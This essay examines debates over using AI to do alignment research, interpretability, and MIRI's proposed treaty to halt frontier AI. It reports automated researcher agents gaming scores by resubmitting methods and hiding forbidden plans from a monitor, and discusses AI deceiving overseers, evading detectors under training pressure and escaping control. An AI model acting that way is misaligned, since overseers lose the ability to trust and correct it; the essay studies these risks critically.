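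Anthropic has since reported several early attempts. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) introduced an agent that, with little human help, reduces faults such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes agents that studied how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one.

### The August 2026 study

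Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the largest test so far, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their automated researchers, built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and making up facts. Five agents at a time worked on one fault in a small open model for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the scores and tried again. Agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions.

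The score is the share of the gap to perfection that a method closes. If a model is honest in 40 per cent of cases before training and 85 per cent afterwards, the method has closed 45 points of a 60-point gap, or 75 per cent. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five tests, so a method scored zero overall if it brought no improvement on at least one test.

The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults they also did better than no treatment on a test the agents had never seen, and they kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

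For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

Chen and colleagues say the comparison between the AI and the humans is not direct. The humans could not try an idea, see the score and improve it, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, a selection that favours lucky ones. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact, so the AI had little to beat. For deception, Anthropic's summary reports 85 per cent for the AI and 20 per cent for the humans, but the human figure is the average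 of their proposals. Claude's best method did only about 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

### Whether the researcher would already be dangerous

Yudkowsky's first objection, in "AGI Ruin" (published by MIRI), is that anything substantially smarter than people is a threat and could probably escape their control merely by producing outputs for them to look at. If only such an AI can solve alignment, developers have to align it before it can help them. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture and is about as pessimistic, told Reuters that the human-level AI could run amok before anyone got it to work on safety.

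Leike replied that alignment comes in degrees, and that making a roughly human-level system trustworthy enough to do research is much easier than solving the whole problem. He compared the plan to the first compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine code. Nobody would write a modern compiler directly in machine code, so programmers wrote a minimal one that way and used it to build a better one in the new language.

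Leahy called Leike's point about degrees sensible and said his remaining crux was how OpenAI would make sure that the system was human-level "and no more". Leike answered that models were moving through the human range fairly slowly, and that he expected a period in which they would be very useful for alignment research, as long as they were aligned well enough. He wrote this in a comment on *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a sceptical review by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares much of Yudkowsky's outlook.

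Leike also argued that if the smartest humans could solve alignment, an equally smart AI should be able to, and if they couldn't, no plan that relies on humans will work. This leaves out the critics' main worry, which is whether the AI would want to solve it. An AI might give a wrong answer because it is trying to take control, which is usually not true of a human researcher.

Mowshowitz thought that flaws would accumulate along the chain, as in a game of telephone. If each of twenty handovers had a 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious hidden flaw, the chance of at least one would be about a third. Leike answered that the chain passes on ideas, not values. If an AI invents a better training method and people use it on the next model, people are still doing the aligning, and the AI's flaws need not carry over. This is a good answer if people can judge whether the method works.

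The August study is some evidence for Leike's view, because Claude Opus 4.8 did useful alignment research without overpowering humans. But it mostly refined known techniques. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of its proposals used the same published approach, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Yudkowsky could accept all the study's figures and still think that finding the missing ideas requires a much more dangerous AI. Someone quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", because the models are not really superhuman.

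### Whether people can check the answer

Leike was optimistic mainly because he thought checking work is easier than generating it. A proof can take years to find and an afternoon to verify, and anyone who knows the rules can tell who has won a game of chess. He gave the example of an AI that proves theorems, which doesn't need to be trustworthy because an ordinary program can check every step.

The critics accept the example but doubt that alignment research resembles it. Yudkowsky argues in "AGI Ruin" that no output of an AI is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before they use it. Soares complained in a 2023 essay that the field has no reliable way to recognise progress even when humans produce it. (His dispute with Christiano over latent knowledge is an example.)

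Wentworth's objection applies even if the AI isn't hostile. In a 2025 essay, he argued that "slop", research that looks right to its readers but is wrong, is a more likely failure than sabotage. The developers would believe they had solved alignment, build a superintelligence and lose control of it. Slop is in one respect harder to guard against than sabotage, because a monitor has no plot to discover.

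Mowshowitz went through Leike's examples. He said it is easy to see who has won a chess game, but judging who is ahead in the middle of one takes nearly the same skill as playing. Building Twitter, he said, may have been easier than working out what it did to society. Leike had also cited a 77 per cent rate of agreement between reviewers on whether to accept a scientific paper, which Mowshowitz thought was terrible. When two reviewers disagree, one of them must be wrong, so disagreement on 23 per cent of papers means that at least 11.5 per cent of the verdicts are mistaken. He added that it doesn't help much if checking is easy 99 per cent of the time, because an AI that wanted to deceive people would do it in the other 1 per cent.

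Leike conceded that it can be very hard to tell who is winning a game, but maintained that it is easy to tell who has won. The critics think that with alignment, people get to see only one final outcome. Leike himself had listed as an open question whether checking code is still easier than writing it when the checker isn't allowed to run it. People would be in that position with a program they feared.

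Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give the most careful statement of the problem. They are not adversarial critics, and they assume for the sake of argument that the AI systems doing the research are not plotting anything. They separate tasks with clear criteria from "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", on which people make systematic errors. One such task is deciding what a set of experiments implies about a future AI. Training an AI to win human approval on these tasks removes only the mistakes that people notice. The AI may also make mistakes unlike those human reviewers have learned to look for.

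Adding up the evidence is another such task. Suppose ten tests each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous AI. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and they all fail if it is false, the chance is at least 5 per cent. Copies of one model are likely to share assumptions, so a hundred reports from them may provide little more evidence than one.

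The August study avoided these tasks. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests already measure, so nobody had to judge by eye whether a method had worked. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a luckier score, and in others it tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods they reported involved cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 was both the agent and the monitor, so the monitor would have missed any trick that the model could not recognise as cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cases, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but later models may not.

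### Whether the same tools speed up capability research

Soares argued in the same 2023 essay that alignment research and capability research are hard to separate. An AI that can design experiments on honesty can also design experiments on making models smarter, and its owner can switch it from one to the other.

The outcome depends on how much AI speeds up alignment research relative to capabilities research. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of research and dangerous AI needs five. If a tool makes both ten times as fast, alignment takes one year and dangerous AI takes six months, so the danger still comes first. If the tool speeds up alignment tenfold and capabilities only threefold, alignment still takes one year but dangerous AI takes twenty months. Soares has also suggested that some necessary parts of alignment research may be hard to speed up at all, which would make it more likely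 that dangerous AI comes first.

Leike said developers would automate machine-learning research in any case, so the best his team could do was be ready to use the same systems for alignment as soon as they existed. He did not claim that the ratio would be favourable. Mowshowitz replied that Leike's reasoning was an argument for deep pessimism. I think both can be right, since a plan may be the best available response to a very bad situation.

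Chen and colleagues, who developed the automated researchers, share part of the worry. They could test hundreds of ideas because each test took half an hour on one chip. They expect harder faults to appear only when an AI works for days at a time, which would make each experiment much longer. They warn that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

### The limited role that some critics allow

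In chapter 11 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a weak version of the plan, in which fairly unintelligent AIs help people with interpretability, from a strong one, in which AIs solve alignment. They are willing to believe that the weak version could make progress, but being able to read an AI's thoughts isn't enough to know how to change what it wants. In the grades taken from Soares's comparison, the weak version is a "useful aid" and the strong one is "off target", because it assumes that somebody can already align the AI doing the research.

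A commenter on *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 statement of its case, conceded a little more. He was apparently one of its authors, and was answering a reader who expected roughly human-level AIs to be available to help. He agreed that research on controlling untrusted AIs is important and is more likely to succeed if progress is gradual, but he was more pessimistic than the reader about relying on those AIs at the critical moment. Mowshowitz thought narrow tools such as the theorem prover would be useful too, though he did not think OpenAI meant anything that modest.

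There is no known public response from Yudkowsky, Soares or Wentworth to the August 2026 study. The study was about two months old in early October, so the lack of one shows very little.

### What would count against the critics

A better score on a known fault would not change the critics' minds much, since none of the three objections implies that an AI cannot raise a score. A laboratory could test the objection about checking more directly by giving outside experts a hundred safety assessments written by an AI better at the subject than they are. A second AI would plant a serious error in half of them and make each error as convincing as it could. If the experts, with whatever AI help they liked, found nearly all the errors and rejected few of the sound assessments, it would be much harder to argue that people can't tell a good answer from a persuasive one. In 2023, Leike expected useful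 evidence soon on a related question, whether AI could detect problems that developers had deliberately trained it to plant.

The objection about danger would be weakened most if an AI too weak to threaten anyone produced an idea that human researchers had missed and that Soares or Wentworth judged "on target". This would show that the work does not need a dangerous AI, and the critics would have little reason to object to the choice of judges.

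None of the three seems to have named a result of either kind. When OpenAI announced its team, Yudkowsky asked Leike how he would tell if he was failing or moving too slowly. Leike said he would measure progress on parts of the research, see how well the alignment of GPT-5 went, and watch how fast the technology developed. Yudkowsky's question was fair, but the critics should also say how they would tell if the plan was succeeding. When someone asked Leahy what OpenAI could do to make him more hopeful, he said he wanted to think about it longer.

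Mowshowitz came closest in 2023. He wrote that if he were pursuing such a plan, he would first try to get a less capable system to align a more capable one. Chen and colleagues have now tried this. They had Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on an index of general capability, correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

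That is an impressive result for a method that needs so few resources, but a weak test of the plan. The two models are almost equally capable, and the early version had already had some alignment-related training. Sonnet 5 was also aiming for a good result on the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score. Mowshowitz had proposed the experiment as a first step and never said that success would change his mind.

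## Interpretability: the research the critics endorse most often

In the weak plan that Yudkowsky and Soares accept as a useful aid, AI systems help people with interpretability, research that tries to work out what a neural network is computing by examining its internal workings. Both men have praised this research repeatedly since 2021, often while saying they have little hope for anything else.

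According to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said in the online question session of September 2021 that Chris Olah was at least doing work that could lead to something important, "which makes him exceptional in the field". Olah began one of the first systematic attempts to work out what the parts of a network do, and worked on this at Google and OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. But Yudkowsky expected him to get "far too little done far too late". He predicted that when a lethal AI arrived, researchers would have an interesting picture of something in layer 47 but still wouldn't know whether the AI was plotting to kill them.

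Soares was more supportive in July 2022, when he wrote, "I full-throatedly endorse humanity putting more effort into interpretability." He made it an exception to his complaint that alignment researchers work on the wrong things. In the same essay, he said he liked a response from his colleague Rob Bensinger that called understanding AI systems the field's big bottleneck.

Yudkowsky reacted most enthusiastically to a demonstration he describes in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book. By his account, researchers asked a language model whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and it chose 9.11. They looked at which parts of the network had been most active on the word "bigger" and read English summaries of what had activated those parts before. According to the summaries, some of the most active parts had responded to the September 11 attacks,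 dates and Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky began applauding "hard" as soon as the demonstration ended.

### Why they prefer it to training for good behaviour

A developer could also have fixed the mistake by training the model on thousands of decimal comparisons, but that would not have shown why the answers were wrong or whether the same confusion would affect other questions. In the demonstration, the researchers found a cause and tested their explanation by changing that cause and, as far as they knew, nothing else.

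The laboratory with 10,000 clean trial runs lacked this kind of knowledge. More trials could not show whether its AI had learned only to please its raters, but a reliable way to read the AI's goal could. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky complains that developers have no general method for giving a system a particular inner property, or even for checking that it has one.

Amodei makes much the same argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), although he runs Anthropic, one of the companies the critics want to stop. He says that testing an AI for deceit by talking to it is like asking people whether they are terrorists, which may teach you something but is obviously unreliable.

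Interpretability would also give researchers something meaningful to prove about an AI. In the 2021 session the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that people should run AI only after proving limits on what it can do. Yudkowsky asked what theorem they would prove. Engineers can prove how large the rounding errors in a network's arithmetic will get, but those errors don't threaten anyone's life. To prove that an AI isn't trying to harm people, somebody would first have to know which of its billions of numbers represent that intention. Yudkowsky thought this would remain hard even if a more orderly representation replaced the numbers, because a machine that learns its own concepts doesn't label them for human readers.

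### What researchers can read so far

Amodei's essay gives a short history of the field. Until about 2020, researchers mostly studied networks that recognise images. They found single neurons that responded to cars and others that responded to wheels, and could trace how wheels underneath helped activate the car neuron. When they turned to language models, a few neurons again had clear meanings, but most responded to many unrelated words and ideas. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting the patterns overlap, which researchers call superposition.

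The overlap blocked progress until several groups found that the sparse autoencoder, a technique from signal processing, could pick out combinations of neurons with clear meanings, which researchers call features. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for musical genres that express discontent. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be at most 3 per cent.

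Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a feature. Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. More recently, researchers have traced circuits, or chains of features. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". By 2025 Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

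One experiment came closer to addressing the critics' question. A team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and challenged other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), had already described an "auditing game" of this sort in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, wanted to know how often the auditors won. Amodei's account of the experiment is encouraging on that point, but people had planted the fault, and he does not suggest that the model was trying to hide it from the tools.

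*The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is gloomier about the same period. It describes the early excitement when researchers found a feature for God in a tiny network of 512 neurons, and the tens of millions of dollars that followed. By its account, the clarity was gone by 2024 or 2025 and everyone was "back to feeling confused and miserable".

### Soares's three conditions

In his 2022 comparison, Soares imagined Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, asking what would happen if people got a lot of interpretability. Soares answered that it would be great, but that it would solve the central difficulty only if three things were true:

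1. The tools keep working on fairly difficult concepts after the AI has gone through a sharp left turn.
2. The AI turns out to have an architecture that makes it especially easy to aim at a concept people choose.
3. The tools give people such a deep understanding of the AI that they can do the aiming.

He was sceptical of all three, and the results since then bear on each of them differently.

The field has already seen a mild version of the failure he fears in the first condition. Methods that worked on image networks did not work on most of a language model, much as Soares's imaginary brain scanner could read an animal's vision but not its later thoughts about topology. Researchers found a replacement, but they had time to look and the language model was not dangerous in the meantime. They might have neither advantage after a sharp left turn.

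How often this would happen depends on how strange an AI's concepts become. Yudkowsky thinks a network's thoughts are probably alien already. Olah expected a more gradual change. In the comments on Hubinger's post, he guessed that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that taught itself to play far better than any human, used concepts that no human player has. He hoped people could still learn them with effort, though with more effort as systems became more capable. Filan was unconvinced. He wrote that Go players had learned a good deal from watching strong programs play, but that as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside one.

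The Golden Gate experiment is the nearest thing to evidence on the second condition. Researchers chose a concept, found it in the network and made it dominate the model's behaviour. But the model only talked about the bridge and made no plans to benefit or protect it. Nobody knows whether a similar adjustment would give a more capable AI a lasting goal.

On the third, Soares thought that researchers were not even trying. He saw them choosing easier targets, and said their progress was consistent with never reaching the ambitious ones. This may be unfair to Olah, who in 2019 wanted to turn an entire network into code that people could read, even if the code was as long as the core of the Linux operating system. His colleague Gabriel Goh explained in the comments that the readable version should be able to replace the original network with no loss of accuracy. That is a very ambitious goal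 for understanding a network, but Soares also wanted researchers to be able to reshape an AI quickly enough to matter. Filan doubted that the method would scale, because Olah's team was inspecting neurons and connections by hand.

Soares expected interpretability in practice to be a "force-multiplier", something that improves another plan once somebody has one. That makes it a "useful aid" in the grades taken from his comparison, and well worth funding. He would move it up to "on target" if its researchers aimed at the sharp left turn, and he said he would count this as a real attempt on the central difficulty even if he had little hope of their success.

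### Finding a bad intention does not remove it

"AGI Ruin" contains two objections that would apply even if interpretability tools worked well. The first is that if researchers discovered that a moderately capable AI was planning to kill everyone, they could refuse to run it, but they still wouldn't know how to build a stronger one without such a plan. Yudkowsky wrote that if DeepMind shut its system down for this reason, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world two years later.

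He and Soares kept this objection in the 2025 book. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from its online supplement, applies it to AI systems that do alignment research. Developers who are very lucky might catch an AI thinking about which parts of its plan the operators are least likely to understand, and would then know not to trust it. They could ask for new plans until they saw no flaw in one, but the flaw might only have become too complicated for them to see.

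Amodei has a partial answer. He thinks people disagree so much about deceptive AI because nobody has caught a model "red-handed" thinking deceptively in a realistic setting, and that this makes it hard to rally support for action. If interpretability tools clearly showed an AI planning to kill people, that might persuade a rival company or a government to stop, even if nobody learned how to fix the AI. In his Facebook example, Yudkowsky assumes the rival would carry on regardless. That was a reasonable guess in 2022, but he has underestimated people before.

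In the supplement, he and Soares are still pessimistic about how companies would respond to a warning. They imagine a young AI that has not yet thought of deceiving anyone. It regularly tells its operators that when it grows up it will betray them and build a superintelligence for its own strange purposes. The company blames the writings of AI alarmists in the training data and trains the AI to stop saying such things. Enough of this training practically teaches the AI to deceive the company.

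### Training against a detector

The other objection in "AGI Ruin" is a reason that story could come true even with good tools. If developers punish a system whenever a detector finds a bad thought, training pushes the system both to have fewer bad thoughts and to have bad thoughts that the detector misses, since either change avoids punishment.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 versions of an AI, of which 900 work honestly and 100 plan to cheat. The laboratory's detector recognises the plan in 90 of the cheats, but the other ten represent it in a form that the detector can't read. Deleting the 90 reduces the share of cheats from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, so the detector has been useful, but it can't find any of the ten that remain.

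The laboratory then continues training. Cheating earns a higher score on the task, so in each round a hidden cheat leaves 1.5 times as many copies as an honest version. At the start, there is one hidden cheat for every 90 honest versions. After 12 rounds, hidden cheats make up about 59 per cent of the total, and the detector still shows nothing wrong.

Real training usually adjusts one network in many small steps instead of choosing among copies, but the pressure is similar. The penalty falls whether a change removes the plan or moves it outside what the detector monitors, and moving the plan also keeps whatever reward the cheating earned.

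Developers can avoid much of this by keeping the detector out of training and using it only as a final test. If it found a problem, they would start again from scratch, as in the first of Hubinger's eleven proposals. In the example, if every fresh attempt has the same chances, about 1 per cent of the versions that pass will be cheats, however many times the laboratory starts again.

How reassuring that is depends on how common cheats were to begin with. Yudkowsky expects nearly every very capable AI built by current methods to have goals that would kill us. If 990 of the 1,000 versions were cheats, the same detector would pass 99 of them along with the ten honest ones, and a version that passed would have a 91 per cent chance of being a cheat. With a detector that missed only one cheat in a hundred, the chance would fall to just under 50 per cent. If every cheat is lethal, this is Yudkowsky's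 own limit, so a good enough detector could satisfy him in principle. He would doubt that it could stay that accurate on an AI much smarter than its makers.

Amodei wants to use interpretability somewhat as doctors use brain scans, scanning a patient before and after prescribing a drug to see whether it is working. A developer who keeps changing an AI's treatment until the scan looks clean is selecting for clean scans, which is a slow version of training against the detector. In the example above, a few rounds would do little harm, but thousands would do a lot. A second detector, built on different principles and never allowed to influence the treatment, would help as long as the two did not miss the same things.

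Soares has predicted that developers who find dangerous abilities in an AI will train against their own transparency tools, carry on to disaster some other way, or realise they are in deep trouble and slow down a great deal.

### Whether it will be ready in time

In 2021 Yudkowsky complained that Olah's work would come too late, and Amodei's forecasts do not clearly contradict him. In 2025 Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts came true, the AI would arrive at least three years before the tools for checking it.

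He called this a race. To win it, he proposed that more researchers join the field, that companies disclose how they use the tools, and that democracies restrict chip sales to China so that they could spend part of their lead on interpretability. He thought the restrictions might produce a lead of one or two years, which would not cover a three-year gap. Anthropic also set itself the faster goal of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Even that would not satisfy the critics, because a deceptive AI could be among the problems the tools miss.

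Some people in AI safety judge interpretability research more harshly than Yudkowsky and Soares do. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, from August 2023, examines the ways the research might reduce the danger and finds most of them inadequate. Its author still considered the work commendable but no longer a priority.

### Whether it would help the wrong side

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares called interpretability some of the best research that large numbers of people can do step by step, but warned that understanding how an AI works may also show people how to make it more capable. He guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights, and that keeping its work secret would slow its growth. But if the field ever succeeded well enough to matter, he expected researchers to find serious capability improvements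 before their work saved anyone, and he wanted them to stop publishing before then. He said he would feel almost pure enthusiasm for a network of researchers at different organisations who shared their findings with each other and promised not to use them to make AI more powerful.

Olah had considered the same problem in 2019 and was less worried. Developers were already making rapid progress by trial and error, and he thought researchers would have to understand models much better before they could compete by using that understanding to design them. So he expected interpretability to help safety well before it sped up capabilities. The best example he could find of it improving a model was a fix for checkerboard patterns in generated images. Hubinger added that even if understanding models made AGI arrive sooner, it might still be worth having, since companies in a hurry would then be building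 AGI more safely.

Another commenter on Hubinger's post worried that a little understanding could be worse than none if it were enough to build a powerful AI but not enough to align it. Rohin Shah replied that in nearly every kind of engineering, people who understand their materials are more likely to build things that do what they want. But he said he would trust this argument much less if AI capabilities jumped suddenly, as Soares expects.

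A commenter on Soares's essay objected to the secrecy. He compared interpretability tools to cars and guns, which users improved through thousands of small changes. He argued that closing the field would do enormous damage if it needs a widely used software package more than one great insight. He would rather have AI six months further along, with everyone able to look inside their models, than go without the tools. Soares had said that this trade-off was not his to make and left it to the researchers.

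## A halt to AI development: the plan the critics now recommend

If alignment research, including interpretability, will come too late, one remedy is to delay dangerous AI. Yudkowsky saw little value in this in 2021. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, somebody asked whether campaigners could make the public so afraid of AI research that every project became hard to run. He guessed that this might cause a delay of three months, or perhaps two years, and asked, "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?"

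He did value time. In the same session he described the years left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up whenever they publish, and he wished companies would reward people for keeping results to themselves. But he did not trust a frightened public to do what the campaigners wanted. He thought officials might conclude that their own government had to build AGI first, and that if a technical breakthrough came, public fear might make it impossible to run a project that used it.

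Soares was more favourable in July 2022. He called sufficiently good global coordination "a win condition" and endorsed attempts to achieve it, but he thought it couldn't be done. He said anyone who disagreed should practise by getting the world to prepare for the next pandemic. He also doubted that coordination would relieve enough pressure, because officials can't tell real solutions from bad ones and the cost of building an unaligned AGI falls every year.

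Eight months later, Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, backed by an international agreement with real enforcement powers. MIRI made a halt its main policy objective the same year, having lost hope in technical work and gained some in politics. Yudkowsky's article was TIME's most visited page for a week, and when Bourgon attended a Senate forum on AI, Chuck Schumer opened it by asking everyone for their probability of doom. If governments would not agree to a moratorium, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to later stop a dangerous project or the whole field.

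Yudkowsky and Soares wanted people to use the delay from a halt to enhance human intelligence, though Soares had doubted in 2022 that there was time for this.

### What the draft agreement would do

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has written the plan as a legal text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen proposed articles, each with a commentary. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The newer version relies less on a central international body and more on the intelligence agencies of the United States and China.

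The agreement would stop AI from becoming more capable but let people keep using existing AI. Developers make AI more capable by using more computation and by finding better methods, so the draft restricts both. It measures computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and counts chips in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
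| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

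Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Many developers already exceed the upper limit of 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, took about 3 × 10^24, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict how capable a model will be from the size of its training run. The agreement's technical staff could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

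The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, which could act only if all its members agreed. Inspectors would watch the declared chips with cameras and power meters, and rerun some of the work to check that the owners had reported it truthfully. They could also require slow cables between the chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The inspectors would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

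Enforcement would normally start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, even in a country that never signed. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents. Abecassis describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against a common threat.

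The agreement would have no end date, and Scher and colleagues expect it might need to last for decades. They suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single cautious development project that the whole world can monitor.

MIRI does not seem to have revised these terms in 2026. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) is a shortened version of the same draft. In July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the paper in conference proceedings, still claiming that the plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". Their team's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers how to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, but leaves open which research to forbid.

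### Hidden chips

A reviewer with a security mindset would begin by looking for undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues think a government could hardly hide 100,000 H100s, and that intelligence agencies could probably find 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think it may be quite difficult to find fewer than 100. Smugglers have probably already taken 100,000 to a million H100s into China.

A thousand H100s draw about 0.7 megawatts, so they would be hard to spot by satellite. They could reach the forbidden 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, and about thirty times that if they went undetected for a year.

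MIRI proposes combining many detection methods. Investigators would go through years of sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. They would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100, with the rest following over two years. Except for the very largest clusters, each deadline is close to the time a cluster of that size would need to finish a forbidden training run. But the legal text requires countries to declare and consolidate all of these clusters within 120 days, so either the text or the schedule needs changing.

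A more serious flaw in the draft is that any inspection of a suspected secret site needs the unanimous consent of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. The other could then rely only on its spies and on its right under the agreement to act alone if it had credible evidence.

Someone cheating with 1,000 chips would probably not get a superintelligence, at least with the methods of 2025, since companies had openly trained dozens of models above the limit without producing one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that several international proposals depend on technology that is not yet good enough, such as chips that reliably meter their own use. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate that secure chips are two to five years away, and would station inspectors on site until then.

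### Better algorithms

The margin of safety shrinks as methods improve. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed for a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. Nobody knows how much a superintelligence would need, but suppose it is 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. If the requirement kept falling at the same rate, it would drop below 10^24 FLOP after a little over six years. Somebody with 16 undeclared H100s could then train one in two more years, and eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous.

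This is why the draft also restricts research into better ways to train general AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and improvements to AI chips. If the restrictions cut the yearly gain from threefold to 12 per cent, the same thousandfold saving would take about 60 years. A halt meant to last for decades therefore depends on the research limits at least as much as on the chip limits.

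The ban is much harder to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so inspectors could interview many of them and track their jobs. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computation by itself.

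AI systems could do forbidden research too. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could contribute much. A year later, Claude Opus 4.8 was designing and testing its own training methods in Anthropic's alignment study. If companies' existing models can do such work, inspectors have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledges that harmless AI activity is hard to distinguish from dangerous activity. Scher and colleagues also warn in the draft that this monitoring might become impossible if governments wait too long.

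The ban could also prohibit the alignment research that the halt is supposed to make time for, since Soares himself thinks such research is hard to separate from capability research. The officials whose judgment he doubted in 2022 would have to decide which experiments to allow.

### Countries that leave

A country may withdraw with a year's notice if it decides that its supreme interests are at stake. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment, and the remaining members may still attack any dangerous project it starts afterwards. Scher and colleagues admit that this may not be enough. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

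An attack on American or Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that even a handful of major governments could not stop others from building AGI unless they were willing to risk nuclear war. The draft agreement depends on each side believing that the other would act. Scher and colleagues also list ways to make leaving it harder. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or make chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Destroying all AI chips would be safer still, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips because they want people to go on benefiting from existing AI.

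*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that an agreement holds only while each country can still respond to a secret advance before it becomes decisive. If a secret project would gain a decisive lead in six months, and the other country needed nine to discover it and respond, neither could safely sign. The paper also finds that restricting a trailing country's research lengthens the time it needs to catch up. MIRI's research ban might therefore make cheating more dangerous for the country that obeyed the agreement, unless that country could stop the cheat by force. Safety research by both sides, however, makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting.

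### When to start again

The draft is weakest on how the halt would end. Scher and colleagues want a long record of solved alignment problems, but researchers could build that record only on systems too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this kind of evidence when a developer offers it. They also think the field has no reliable way to recognise progress, so agreement among experts should not reassure them much either.

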